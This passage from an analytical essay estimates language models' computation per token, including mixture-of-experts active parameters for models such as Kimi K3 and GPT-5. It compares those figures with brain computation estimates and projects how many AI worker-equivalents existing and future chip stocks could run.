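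OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' designs, but response times give some indication of how computation per token grows with prompt length. Epoch AI sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to several models with reasoning switched off and timed the wait for the first token of the reply. Reading a long prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy, so the wait should roughly track the FLOP required. The fitted curves suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol takes 2.8 times as long to process a token at the end of a million-token prompt as one at the start, and GPT-6 Astra 2.1 times as long. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no measurable increase. The results for Claude Opus 5 were too noisy to be conclusive, though a straight line, which implies a constant time per token, fitted them well. The 2-FLOP rule is therefore a fair guide for these models at ordinary prompt lengths, but may be too low by a factor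 of two or three at extreme lengths.

### Models that use a fraction of their parameters

GPT-3 and the Llama 3 model are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. Most large models are now mixtures of experts. The part of each layer that follows attention consists of many separate networks, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. It has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. These totals imply that each expert holds about 5.7 billion parameters across all layers and that the shared parts hold 1.7 billion. The model needs as much arithmetic per token as a dense model of 13 billion parameters, but it needs memory for all 47 billion.

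Kimi K3 takes the idea much further. Kimi lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, with a router that picks 16 of 896 experts in each layer. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the router scores every expert, adds a correction specific to that expert, and takes the 16 highest. The paper also lists three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 for each expert, or 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold 2.7 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model, but the 16 chosen in each layer contribute only 49 billion of the active parameters. The other 55 billion are in attention, two experts that are always on, and other shared parts. These process every token, so skipping the chosen experts entirely would only roughly halve K3's computation per token.

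K3 uses only 4 percent of its parameters to process each token. The rest are grouped into whole matrices, unlike the brain's silent synapses, so the chip can skip them and its matrix units can still work efficiently on the parameters in use.

Announcements of new models tend to lead with the total parameter count, as in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). A dense model with a trillion parameters would need 2×10^12 FLOP per token. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that needs 6.4×10^10 FLOP per token, about a thirtieth as much.

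### Figures for named models

The number of active parameters is public for open-weight models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists two figures, 8 billion and 16 billion, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* uses the higher one.

Only estimates are available for closed models. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 50 to 300 billion active parameters, or 1 to 6×10^11 FLOP per token. Guesses about Anthropic's models vary more. Comparing how fast cloud services generate Claude's tokens with their speed on open models gives about 100 billion active parameters for Claude Opus 4.5. Another method starts from the chips Anthropic probably had for training and assumes the company chose the most efficient model size for them, which gives 650 billion for Opus 4.8 and 1.3 trillion for Mythos 5. But a public estimate for Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos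 5, is only 400 billion.

Thompson, who maintains a large public table of model sizes, warns that an entry of 2 trillion parameters means about 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion on a wider error band. Those are total parameter counts, and estimating how many are active requires a further guess.

Several researchers have tried to infer a model's total number of parameters from what it knows, on the theory that obscure facts can't be compressed and so take up parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI asked models 1,400 factual questions, fitted a line to the scores of open models of known size, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed ones. An early version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found that it rounded negative scores up to zero, which inflated small models' scores and made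 the line too steep. They also found that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After correcting both problems, they estimated about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and about 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. They put little trust in their own estimates because the results changed so much with the method.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses memorised passages instead to get lower bounds on model size. The highest are 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 217 billion for GPT-5.3's chat version. These bounds are compatible with the corrected figures but don't narrow them much.

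Knowledge tests can't show how many parameters are active. In Li's data, total size predicted factual scores much better than active size did. The GPT-5.5 estimate is the weakest in the table below. It assumes that 3 to 6.5 percent of the model's parameters are active, as in the recent open models.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | FLOP per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
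| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 | 175 | 3.5×10^11 | Published size |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1,000 | 32 | 6.4×10^10 | *Kimi K2* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 | 13 | 2.6×10^10 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1,600 | 49 | 9.8×10^10 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 552 | 8 or 16 | 1.6 or 3.2×10^10 | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | 753 | 40 | 8.0×10^10 | Artificial Analysis |
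| Tencent Hy4 (2026) | 774 | 50 | 1.0×10^11 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2,800 | 104 | 2.1×10^11 | Kimi |
| GPT-5 (2025) | unknown | 50 to 300 | 1 to 6×10^11 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | about 1,500 | 45 to 100 | 0.9 to 2×10^11 | Knowledge test, plus an assumed active share |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | unknown | 100 to 650 | 0.2 to 1.3×10^12 | Guesses from speed and from training hardware |
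| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | unknown | 400 to 1,300 | 0.8 to 2.6×10^12 | Guesses, the higher one from training hardware |

FLOP per token is a poor measure of a model's ability, even between models from one company. GPT-3 needed more computation per token in 2020 than any of these open models needs now, though all of them are far more capable. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs about as well as V4-Pro, released the same year, with at most a third as many active parameters.

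### Tokens per second on a brain's budget

The brain estimates are in FLOP per second and the model figures are in FLOP per token, so comparing them requires choosing a speed in tokens per second. Dividing a brain estimate by a model's FLOP per token gives the speed at which that much computing power could run the model.

| Model | Tokens/s at 10^13 FLOP/s | Tokens/s at 10^15 FLOP/s | Tokens/s at 10^17 FLOP/s | FLOP/s used at 50 tokens/s |
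|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 5×10^12 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 4,800 | 480,000 | 1×10^13 |
| GPT-3 | 29 | 2,900 | 290,000 | 1.8×10^13 |
| GPT-5, low estimate | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 5×10^12 |
| GPT-5, high estimate | 17 | 1,700 | 170,000 | 3×10^13 |
| Mythos 5, highest guess | 4 | 380 | 38,000 | 1.3×10^14 |

Fifty tokens per second is a realistic speed for one user's reply. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. At 50 tokens per second, a single reply from GPT-5 uses 5×10^12 to 3×10^13 FLOP/s. That is half to three times the brain's computing power if the bottom of the brain range is right, 0.5 to 3 percent of it if the middle figure is right, and less than a thirtieth of a percent if the top is right. The highest guess for Mythos 5 is only 13 percent of the middle figure.

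All these numbers exclude attention, so a stream with a very long context uses more computation. They also include only arithmetic. A Rubin GPU could process 84,000 K3 tokens a second at its FP8 peak, but 4,200 to 25,000 at the 5 to 30 percent utilisation that Epoch assumes for models in service.

### Do language models think faster than people?

A language model seems to think fast because it writes faster than any person can type, but it seems slow given that a brain, on the middle estimate, has enough computing power to run thousands of such streams of text at once.

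Erdil (2024) took the second view in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Erdil was responding to the argument that AI must think millions of times faster than humans because a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while a neuron fires 1 to 100 times a second. A commenter traced this argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who made it in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

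Erdil objected that nothing useful happens in one clock cycle. On an A100, fetching a number from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles, and the smallest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 of these in a row, because each uses the result of the one before, so a token takes 20 milliseconds and the model produces 50 tokens per second. Batching raises the total output but doesn't speed up any single reply.

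The models of the day used 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token, so a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s could run them at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil therefore saw "no meaningful sense" in which they thought faster than people. Erdil considered total throughput a better test, under which AI cognition could reasonably be called faster if all AI systems together performed far more operations per second than all human brains, whose combined total is about 8×10^24 at the middle estimate.

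The case against the clock-speed argument is strong, but the limit of 50 tokens per second assumes that operators use the chip efficiently, and they can give up some of that efficiency for speed. A model can also get around the one-token-at-a-time rule by drafting several tokens ahead and checking them together in one pass. DeepSeek trains its models to predict more than one token at once for a similar reason.

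In a comment objecting to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an AI chip engineer proposed giving every parameter its own multiplier. An H100 has the equivalent of about 560,000 multipliers, so a model the size of GPT-3 would need 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, but could then run perhaps a million times faster than a brain. Another commenter replied that a single chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, which is too large for light to cross within one cycle of a fast clock. The engineer suggested spreading the work over thousands of chips, each with its own clock, but conceded that nobody would build this soon, since slower machines that share their hardware among users earn more from the same silicon. The proposal shows that physics allows much faster models, which Erdil doesn't deny.

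A second group of commenters wanted to compare speeds only on tasks that both people and machines can do. By that test, the models of early 2024 were already 10 to 100 times faster than people. One commenter calculated that 50 tokens a second is 18,000 lines of code an hour, at least 100 times what a programmer writes, though mostly boilerplate. Erdil replied that speed trades off against quality, since GPT-3.5 answered faster than GPT-4, and a calculator is faster than either, which doesn't mean it thinks faster. The boilerplate caveat is weaker now. Kimi describes K3 as working through long engineering sessions with little supervision, on tasks that include compilers and chip design, so speeds can now be compared fairly on many more tasks.

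In the comments, Erdil used chess to distinguish speed from ability, saying that engines on ordinary computers in 1997 could play as well as the best humans, but only with far more time per move. Another commenter doubted that extra time alone would have been enough, because people searched more selectively and so gained more from long thinking than the engines did. If that is right, extra time can't always make up for a system's lack of speed.

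The most important objection for forecasts is that higher throughput alone doesn't speed up history. Some work has to happen in sequence, so adding more slow researchers can't make it go faster. An AI that did research 10 to 100 times faster than a person would fit decades of such steps into a year. One estimate quoted in the discussion had a median of five times human speed for future models, with anything from half to twenty times plausible. By the same estimate, operators might be able to gain a factor of k² in speed by giving up a factor of k in throughput. A fivefold loss of throughput would then raise the speed from 5 to 125 times human speed, but only 1/125 as many copies could run.

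Others answered that experiments would limit how fast an AI could make progress. In one commenter's example, an AI designs engines almost instantly, but each round of prototypes takes a month to build and another to test, so ten rounds take 20 months. If people would need a century, the speed-up is about 60 times, however fast the AI thinks. The reply was that a fast AI would choose projects with fewer slow steps and simulate more of those that remained. The commenters didn't settle how far simulation could go.

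Erdil's own measure also has a problem, because it compares the FLOP/s a user can get from a chip with an estimate of the FLOP/s the brain uses internally, and a more efficient program might produce the same behaviour with far less. Erdil accepted this but answered that it is still worth knowing how much computation today's method takes, just as it was worth knowing this for GPT-4 even if a more efficient equivalent was on the way. That is fair, but it means a throughput comparison can show only that one side does more arithmetic, not that it does more thinking.

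Output speed determines how long one chain of work takes, and throughput determines how many chains can run at once. Erdil showed that clock rates measure neither. The stronger claim, that models in no sense think faster than people, holds only if all of a brain's estimated operations count as thinking, including those that control breathing and balance.

### What the per-token figure leaves out

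Many of the tokens a reasoning model generates are intermediate steps that don't appear in its answer. K3 always writes these steps, at its highest effort by default. If it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, it uses 4.3×10^15 FLOP in total, 41 times the computation for the answer alone. At the middle estimate, a brain does that much computation in about four seconds. Extra reasoning can also offset a small model's lower computation per token. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget. Flash uses about a quarter as much computation per token, so if it needs four times as many tokens, it uses about as much computation as Pro.

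Processing an input token takes about as much computation as generating an output token. Systems that work through long tasks reread files, web pages and their own earlier steps, so about 98 percent of the tokens they process can be input. Operators store the results for most of these input tokens and reuse them, but the ones that still need computing can outnumber the output tokens several times over.

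Many systems also make several attempts at a problem and keep one. Kimi reports K3's score on ZeroBench, a set of hard visual puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Each solved puzzle can therefore take five times as much computation as a single attempt, and a person or program must still pick out the correct answer. The number of tokens needed to do an hour of human work must be measured separately.

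The forward pass doesn't include learning. A model's parameters stay fixed during it, and new information from a conversation is kept only in the context, which the attention term accounts for. The brain changes its synapses as it works, and Carlsmith's range is meant to cover that as well as signalling. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, because calculating how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A version of GPT-5 that learned from every token would therefore need 3×10^11 to 1.8×10^12 FLOP per token, or 1.5×10^13 to 9×10^13 FLOP/s for a 50-token stream. This threefold increase is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain. A bigger drawback is that copies that learned separately would lose the efficiency gained from batching. It is also unclear whether updating on every token would work, since developers now train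 models on trillions of carefully chosen tokens (33 trillion for V4-Pro) before anyone uses them.

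## Computation per human worker, and how many could be run

The number of AI workers a set of chips could run is the computation the chips can supply divided by the computation each worker needs. One way to find the computation per worker is to use a brain estimate, usually 10^15 FLOP/s, which assumes that software able to do a person's work will need about as much computation as a person's brain. The other is to estimate how many tokens a model needs to do the work and multiply by its FLOP per token.

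In these estimates, one worker means the amount of work one person does. A copy of a model that does ten times as much counts as ten workers, and ten slow copies that together do as much as one person count as one.

### Tokens per worker

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, allowed a deliberately generous 10 tokens a second for everything a person writes, says and thinks. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute, or 1.7 a second. Epoch AI assumed that people think at 380 words a minute. At three-quarters of a word per token, that comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second. At the same ratio, people type about 1.2 tokens a second (52 words a minute) and read about 5.3 (238 words a minute).

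These rates all equate one token from a model with one token of human thought, but there is no particular reason the two should be equal. Epoch itself gives the counterexample of translation, which GPT-5 does with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

One can avoid the assumption by counting the tokens a model uses on a task that people have also done. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, knows how long people take on its software tasks. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which is 3 to 33 times as many as Epoch's figure for thinking speed implies.

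### One hour of software work

Epoch estimates that GPT-5 uses 1×10^11 to 6×10^11 FLOP per token. A software task that takes a person an hour uses 100,000 to a million tokens, or 10^16 to 6×10^17 FLOP. Averaged over that hour, this is about 3×10^12 to 2×10^14 FLOP/s. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 3.6×10^18 FLOP in an hour, 6 to 360 times as much as the model uses for the task.

The table applies GPT-5's cost per token to each way of measuring a worker.

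| Measure of a worker | Tokens per second | Tokens per 8-hour day | FLOP per hour of work | FLOP/s while working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 1.7 | 48,000 | 0.6 to 3.6×10^15 | 0.2 to 1×10^12 |
| Thinking speed (Epoch AI) | 8.3 | 240,000 | 0.3 to 1.8×10^16 | 0.8 to 5×10^12 |
| Writing, speech and thought (Davidson) | 10 | 288,000 | 0.4 to 2.2×10^16 | 1 to 6×10^12 |
| METR software tasks | 28 to 280 | 0.8 to 8 million | 10^16 to 6×10^17 | 3×10^12 to 2×10^14 |
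| Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | | | 3.6×10^16 | 10^13 |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | | | 3.6×10^18 | 10^15 |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | | | 3.6×10^20 | 10^17 |

On these tasks, GPT-5 uses less computation than the middle estimate for the brain, and about as much as the bottom of Carlsmith's range. This doesn't make it more efficient than a brain in general, because the figures for GPT-5 cover only work it can do, while the brain's include everything else the brain does during the hour.

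The model's figure is probably somewhat low. Epoch prices the tokens as output, so the count may omit input tokens, which could raise the total several times over. Failed attempts also add to the total. These corrections are still small compared with the gap between 10^16 and 3.6×10^18.

### Seven million workers at OpenAI

Epoch AI used both token measures in October 2025 to estimate how many workers OpenAI could deploy. It put OpenAI's computing power at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 GPU, and assumed that 44 percent, or 480,000, were running models for users. Epoch calculated that these chips supply about 10^25 FLOP a day, roughly an eighth of their FP8 peak.

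At GPT-5's cost per token, that is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch checked this range against usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for customers who reach the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion.

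Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the thinking-speed figure of 240,000 per worker gives about 80 million workers. Dividing by METR's 0.8 to 8 million tokens gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch's combined median is 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This median is close to 7.6 million, the middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale, so the thinking-speed figure seems to have widened the interval more than it moved the median.

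Seven million workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million, but less than 1% of the world's workforce. Epoch concluded that so few workers could not by themselves cause explosive economic growth, even if they could do every job.

Epoch then divided the computing supply by an estimate of the brain's computing power. A supply of 10^25 FLOP a day is 1.2×10^20 FLOP/s, enough for about 100,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Epoch describes this as "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate of 7 million, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.

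Even a factor of 70 overstates the gap, because the two methods use different working hours. The token method divides the chips' output over 24 hours by what a person produces in eight, so each day of output counts as three shifts. The brain method divides by the computation a brain does in 24 hours. If it used eight-hour shifts too, the 10^25 FLOP would supply about 350,000 workers at 10^15 FLOP/s each, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20.

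The gap also depends on which brain estimate one uses. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the same chips supply 35 million eight-hour workers, which is five times Epoch's median, and at 10^17 FLOP/s they supply 3,500. Except for its upper end, Epoch's wide interval falls within this range.

### Reusing the chips that trained the model

Another problem with estimates for future AI systems is that nobody knows how many chips the developer will have. Researchers usually infer the number from the training run, since a company that has just trained a model has the chips it used.

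Davidson estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips used to train it. A training run of 3×10^25 FLOP over 115 days needs chips that supply 3×10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, those chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. For GPT-5, Davidson assumed ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training would then take 100 times as much computation and generating each token ten times as much, so the chips used for training could run ten times as many copies, or 3 million. The same reasoning gives 30 million copies for GPT-6.

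Aschenbrenner assumed instead that computation per token would stay flat, because OpenAI's prices had not risen between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and estimated perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a training cluster of about 2027 could run "millions of instances" at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Training takes three times as much computation per token as running a model, so the chips that trained a model can process three times as many tokens as it was trained on, in the same time and at the same utilisation. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If DeepSeek spent 100 days, a common length for large runs, training V4-Pro on its 33 trillion tokens, the same chips could process about a trillion tokens a day. That is enough for 4 million workers at Epoch's thinking speed, or 120,000 to 1.2 million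 at METR's rates. Utilisation is usually lower when running a model, so the true numbers would be smaller.

The next table extends the calculation to 2030. Researchers at Epoch AI have projected that the largest feasible training run before then would use about 2×10^29 FLOP. Completing it in 100 days would require 2.3×10^22 FLOP/s. Each row is based on a different assumption about how much computation a worker would need, and all the token-based rows use Davidson's 10 tokens a second.

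| Assumption | Tokens per second | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and compute per token keep the ratio they had for GPT-3 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Computation per token stays flat from 2024 | 86 billion | 8.6 billion |
| A model 100 times the size of GPT-4, on 102 million H100-equivalents | 260 million | 26 million |
| A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | | 23 million |

The first and second rows differ by a factor of more than 800,000. The first can be discarded because it is based on GPT-3, which took 900 billion times as much computation to train as it takes to run for one token. Training takes three times as much computation per token as running, so keeping that ratio would mean training every future model on only 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 110 times as many.

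The estimate of 8.6 billion comes from multiplying ChatGPT's estimated output in 2024, about 9 million tokens a second, by the growth in training runs since GPT-4, nearly 10,000-fold. The assumption that computation per token stays flat has been fairly accurate, since GPT-3's figure lies within Epoch's range for GPT-5. But the estimate is also based on a fixed number of tokens per task, and models that reason before answering use far more. At METR's rates, the estimate falls to between 300 million and 3 billion.

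The third row starts from an estimate that an H100 running GPT-4 can generate about 256 tokens a second, which already allows for the limits of memory bandwidth. That rate is then divided by 100 for the larger model. The result agrees with the brain row mostly by chance. A model 100 times the size of GPT-4, generating 10 tokens a second, needs several times 10^14 FLOP/s, which is close to the middle brain estimate. Assuming a model ten times larger than GPT-4 would give 260 million workers.

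### Counting by memory bandwidth

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses chips' memory bandwidth, the usual bottleneck in generating tokens, instead of FLOP/s to estimate how many copies could be run. The forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading company automates its own research.

Dean's calculation uses a hypothetical in-house chip of 2027 with 17.8 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB/s. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB at four bits per parameter. This leaves about 11 TB for the stored results of earlier tokens, enough for 440 conversations of 20,000 tokens. The chip can read these 16 TB 45 times a second, so a thousand chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. An operator who wanted faster copies could spread each model over ten chips and run only ten conversations on it. The thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second.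 Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall to about a fifteenth.

For the scenario, Dean chose a point between these extremes and assumed that the company would use 6 percent of its computing power to run AI researchers. That gives 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year, when the model has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters. At 10 tokens a second per person, these copies equal 7 million and 26 million human workers. The forecast's summary gives a higher figure of about a million copies at 500 words a second, which is 2.6 times the output in the detailed table.

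Arithmetic speed also matters. Passing 69 million tokens a second through 10 trillion parameters, as in early 2027, would take 1.4×10^21 FLOP/s, or 1.7 times the FP8 peak of the 400,000 H100-equivalents Dean assigns to the job. The chips could do this only if they ran at FP4, which is twice as fast, and achieved nearly 90 percent of their peak speed. The workload for the end of 2027 would take about half of the FP8 peak, still well above the 5 to 30 percent that Epoch assumes for models in service.

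A newer estimate, in Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), also starts from memory, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make. Li and Bye converted projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 GPUs. They concluded that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. At that scale, agents could work more hours than all knowledge workers in the United States. Li and Bye add that slow data-centre construction could delay the hardware.

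Artificial Analysis measures directly how many agents a system can run, by replaying recorded sessions of real coding agents and adding more sessions until the replies become too slow. The result, in agents per megawatt, already reflects utilisation, FLOP per token and memory traffic, so none of these has to be estimated. One would still need to know how much work each agent does.

### Counting individuals

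*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) asks how many AI systems might come to seem like candidates for moral consideration. Its unit is the digital mind, which Shiller defines by five outward traits, such as lasting goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn, leaving open whether such systems are conscious. Part of the analysis counts some systems as fractions of a mind. Each trait scores 1 to 3, and a system's weight is the square of its total score divided by 225. A system with a total of 10 counts about twice as much as one with 7, and a system with the lowest score on every trait counts as a ninth of a full mind.

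Shiller estimated the number of future digital minds separately from demand, by predicting adoption for each use, and from supply, by projecting the production and efficiency of AI chips and assuming what share would run them. Together, the estimates suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95 percent interval spanning several orders of magnitude. Most would probably be consumer products such as virtual friends, secretaries and game characters.

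These numbers resemble the worker estimates, but the overlap means little because they count different things. If one model on one cluster provides a hundred people with a virtual friend, Shiller counts a hundred individuals. A friend who talks for half an hour a day runs for a sixteenth as long as an eight-hour worker, so the same chips could support sixteen times as many friends as workers if both generate tokens at the same rate.

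Shiller also concluded that computing power is unlikely to be the hard limit, and that what people want and feel comfortable with will matter more. But recent experience with language models in general suggests that computing power may be more of a limit. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. Chips could become plentiful again by the 2030s, but agents that do paid work might use up the supply before anyone builds a billion virtual friends.

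### The world's chips

The broadest version of the calculation uses every AI chip in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million would have been running by then if the lag was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's dense 8-bit peak, so each one represents 1.98×10^15 FLOP/s. The count covers accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It does not subtract retired chips, but they make little difference while the stock is growing so fast.

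The stock at the end of 2026 is considerably larger. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The pace has slowed a little. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock tripled in 2025, an increase of about 13 million H100-equivalents. If 2026 adds 2.5 times as many, the total sold reaches about 53 million, of which a little over 40 million would be running after the same one-quarter lag. Very little of this is Rubin, since Nvidia had recognised no Rubin sales by the quarter that ended in July, according to Epoch AI.

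The table divides both stocks by the three brain estimates, first at peak and then at 5 to 30 percent utilisation. The last row scales up Epoch's figure of 7 million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 per H100-equivalent.

| | 16 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | 40 million (estimate for end of 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8 throughput | 3.2×10^22 FLOP/s | 7.9×10^22 FLOP/s |
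| Brains at 10^13, peak | 3.2 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Brains at 10^15, peak | 32 million | 79 million |
| Brains at 10^17, peak | 320,000 | 790,000 |
| Brains at 10^13, 5 to 30% utilisation | 160 to 950 million | 0.4 to 2.4 billion |
| Brains at 10^15, 5 to 30% utilisation | 1.6 to 9.5 million | 4 to 24 million |
| Brains at 10^17, 5 to 30% utilisation | 16,000 to 95,000 | 40,000 to 240,000 |
| Eight-hour workers, scaled from Epoch's 7 million | 230 million | 580 million |

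The chips running at the end of 2026 have about as much peak arithmetic capacity as the brains of everyone alive if we use the low end of Carlsmith's range, or as the brains of everyone in a medium-sized city if we use the high end. The last row assumes that every chip runs a model like GPT-5 for users and that none are used for training, research or video recommendations. It is also subject to the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate, which ranges from about 13 million to 10 billion for the 2025 stock.

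Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, reached a similar result from electricity use. Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. Sharma removed the share used for cooling and other overhead, then assumed that 5 to 30 percent of the rest ran AI, at 10^12 FLOP per joule. This gives 1.8×10^21 to 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s, which Sharma converts to roughly 10^5 to 10^7 brain-equivalents. The low end should be about 18,000 brain-equivalents, because Sharma's range for the brain goes up to 10^17 FLOP/s. Sharma presents the counts as upper limits on physical capacity and says that most of this computing does nothing recognisable as cognition.

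*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* runs the calculation backwards, starting from AI that does the work of some share of the world's workforce and estimating how much energy it would need. Applying the same approach to computation alone, for the 135 million full-time workers in the United States, gives a daily average of 1.2×10^20 to 7.5×10^21 FLOP/s, based on METR's rates and GPT-5's computation per token. That is 0.4 to 24 percent of the peak of the chips running at the end of 2025, so those chips could have supplied even the high figure at good utilisation. Assuming instead that replacing each worker takes 10^15 FLOP/s during working hours, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power, gives a daily average of 4.5×10^22 FLOP/s, or 1.4 times the peak of all those chips.

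The number of workers implied by a token count is a poor measure of the work done. *Zettabyte urges new standard for quality AI compute as demand surges* (Jing, 2026) reports that Google's monthly token count rose from about 9.7 trillion to more than 3.2 quadrillion in two years. The later count is equivalent to over 400 million workers at 240,000 tokens per worker per day, or 13 to 130 million at METR's rates. It is implausible that Google's models were doing the work of 400 million people in mid-2026. Epoch describes an earlier figure from Google as tokens processed, which would include text the models only read, and a token spent on a casual question replaces very little labour.

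### Abilities, token quality and hours

If a model can't do a task with any number of tokens, the divisor is infinite and the number of workers is zero. Epoch's figure of 7 million applies to the tasks that GPT-5 could do, and Epoch says that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. Running more copies doesn't add the missing skills. If models can do nine-tenths of a job and people must do the rest, each person can finish at most ten times as many jobs, however many copies are running. Estimates that divide by the brain's computing power have the same limitation, because they assume that the right software exists.

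The METR figures come from software tasks, which suit language models unusually well because a model can run its program, check the result and try again. An hour of negotiation or management might need far more tokens, or models might not be able to do it at all. None of the worker estimates above uses measurements from such work.

Differences in token quality add another factor to the divisor. If a model needs 1,000 tokens for each token of human thought, it needs 1,000 times the computation, and 80 million workers become 80,000. Comparing METR's rates with Epoch's thinking speed suggests a factor of 3 to 33 for GPT-5 on software. The factor for a future system is harder to guess, because developers can substitute thinking time for training. Aschenbrenner estimated that letting a model think for the equivalent of a working week might help as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute.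 The first system able to do a given job may therefore need so many tokens that only a few copies could run. That limit need not last long, because a very inefficient system leaves room for easy savings, which a system capable of research could look for itself.

Working hours matter less but cause confusion. Chips that run all day cover three eight-hour shifts. Since they also run at weekends, they supply more than four times the roughly 2,000 hours a year of a full-time job. Dividing total tokens by tokens per worker already accounts for both these extra hours and the chips' speed, so multiplying the result by three for night shifts or by ten for fast copies would count them twice. In practice the gain from longer hours is smaller, because customers send fewer requests at night and operators need spare capacity for the busiest hours.

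### Whose chips count

The leading developers use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, which cover chips used for research and training as well as for running models. The last column adds the conversion at 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% interval (millions) | Brain-equivalents at peak (millions) |
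|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 3.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 3.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 2.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 2.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 1.2 |

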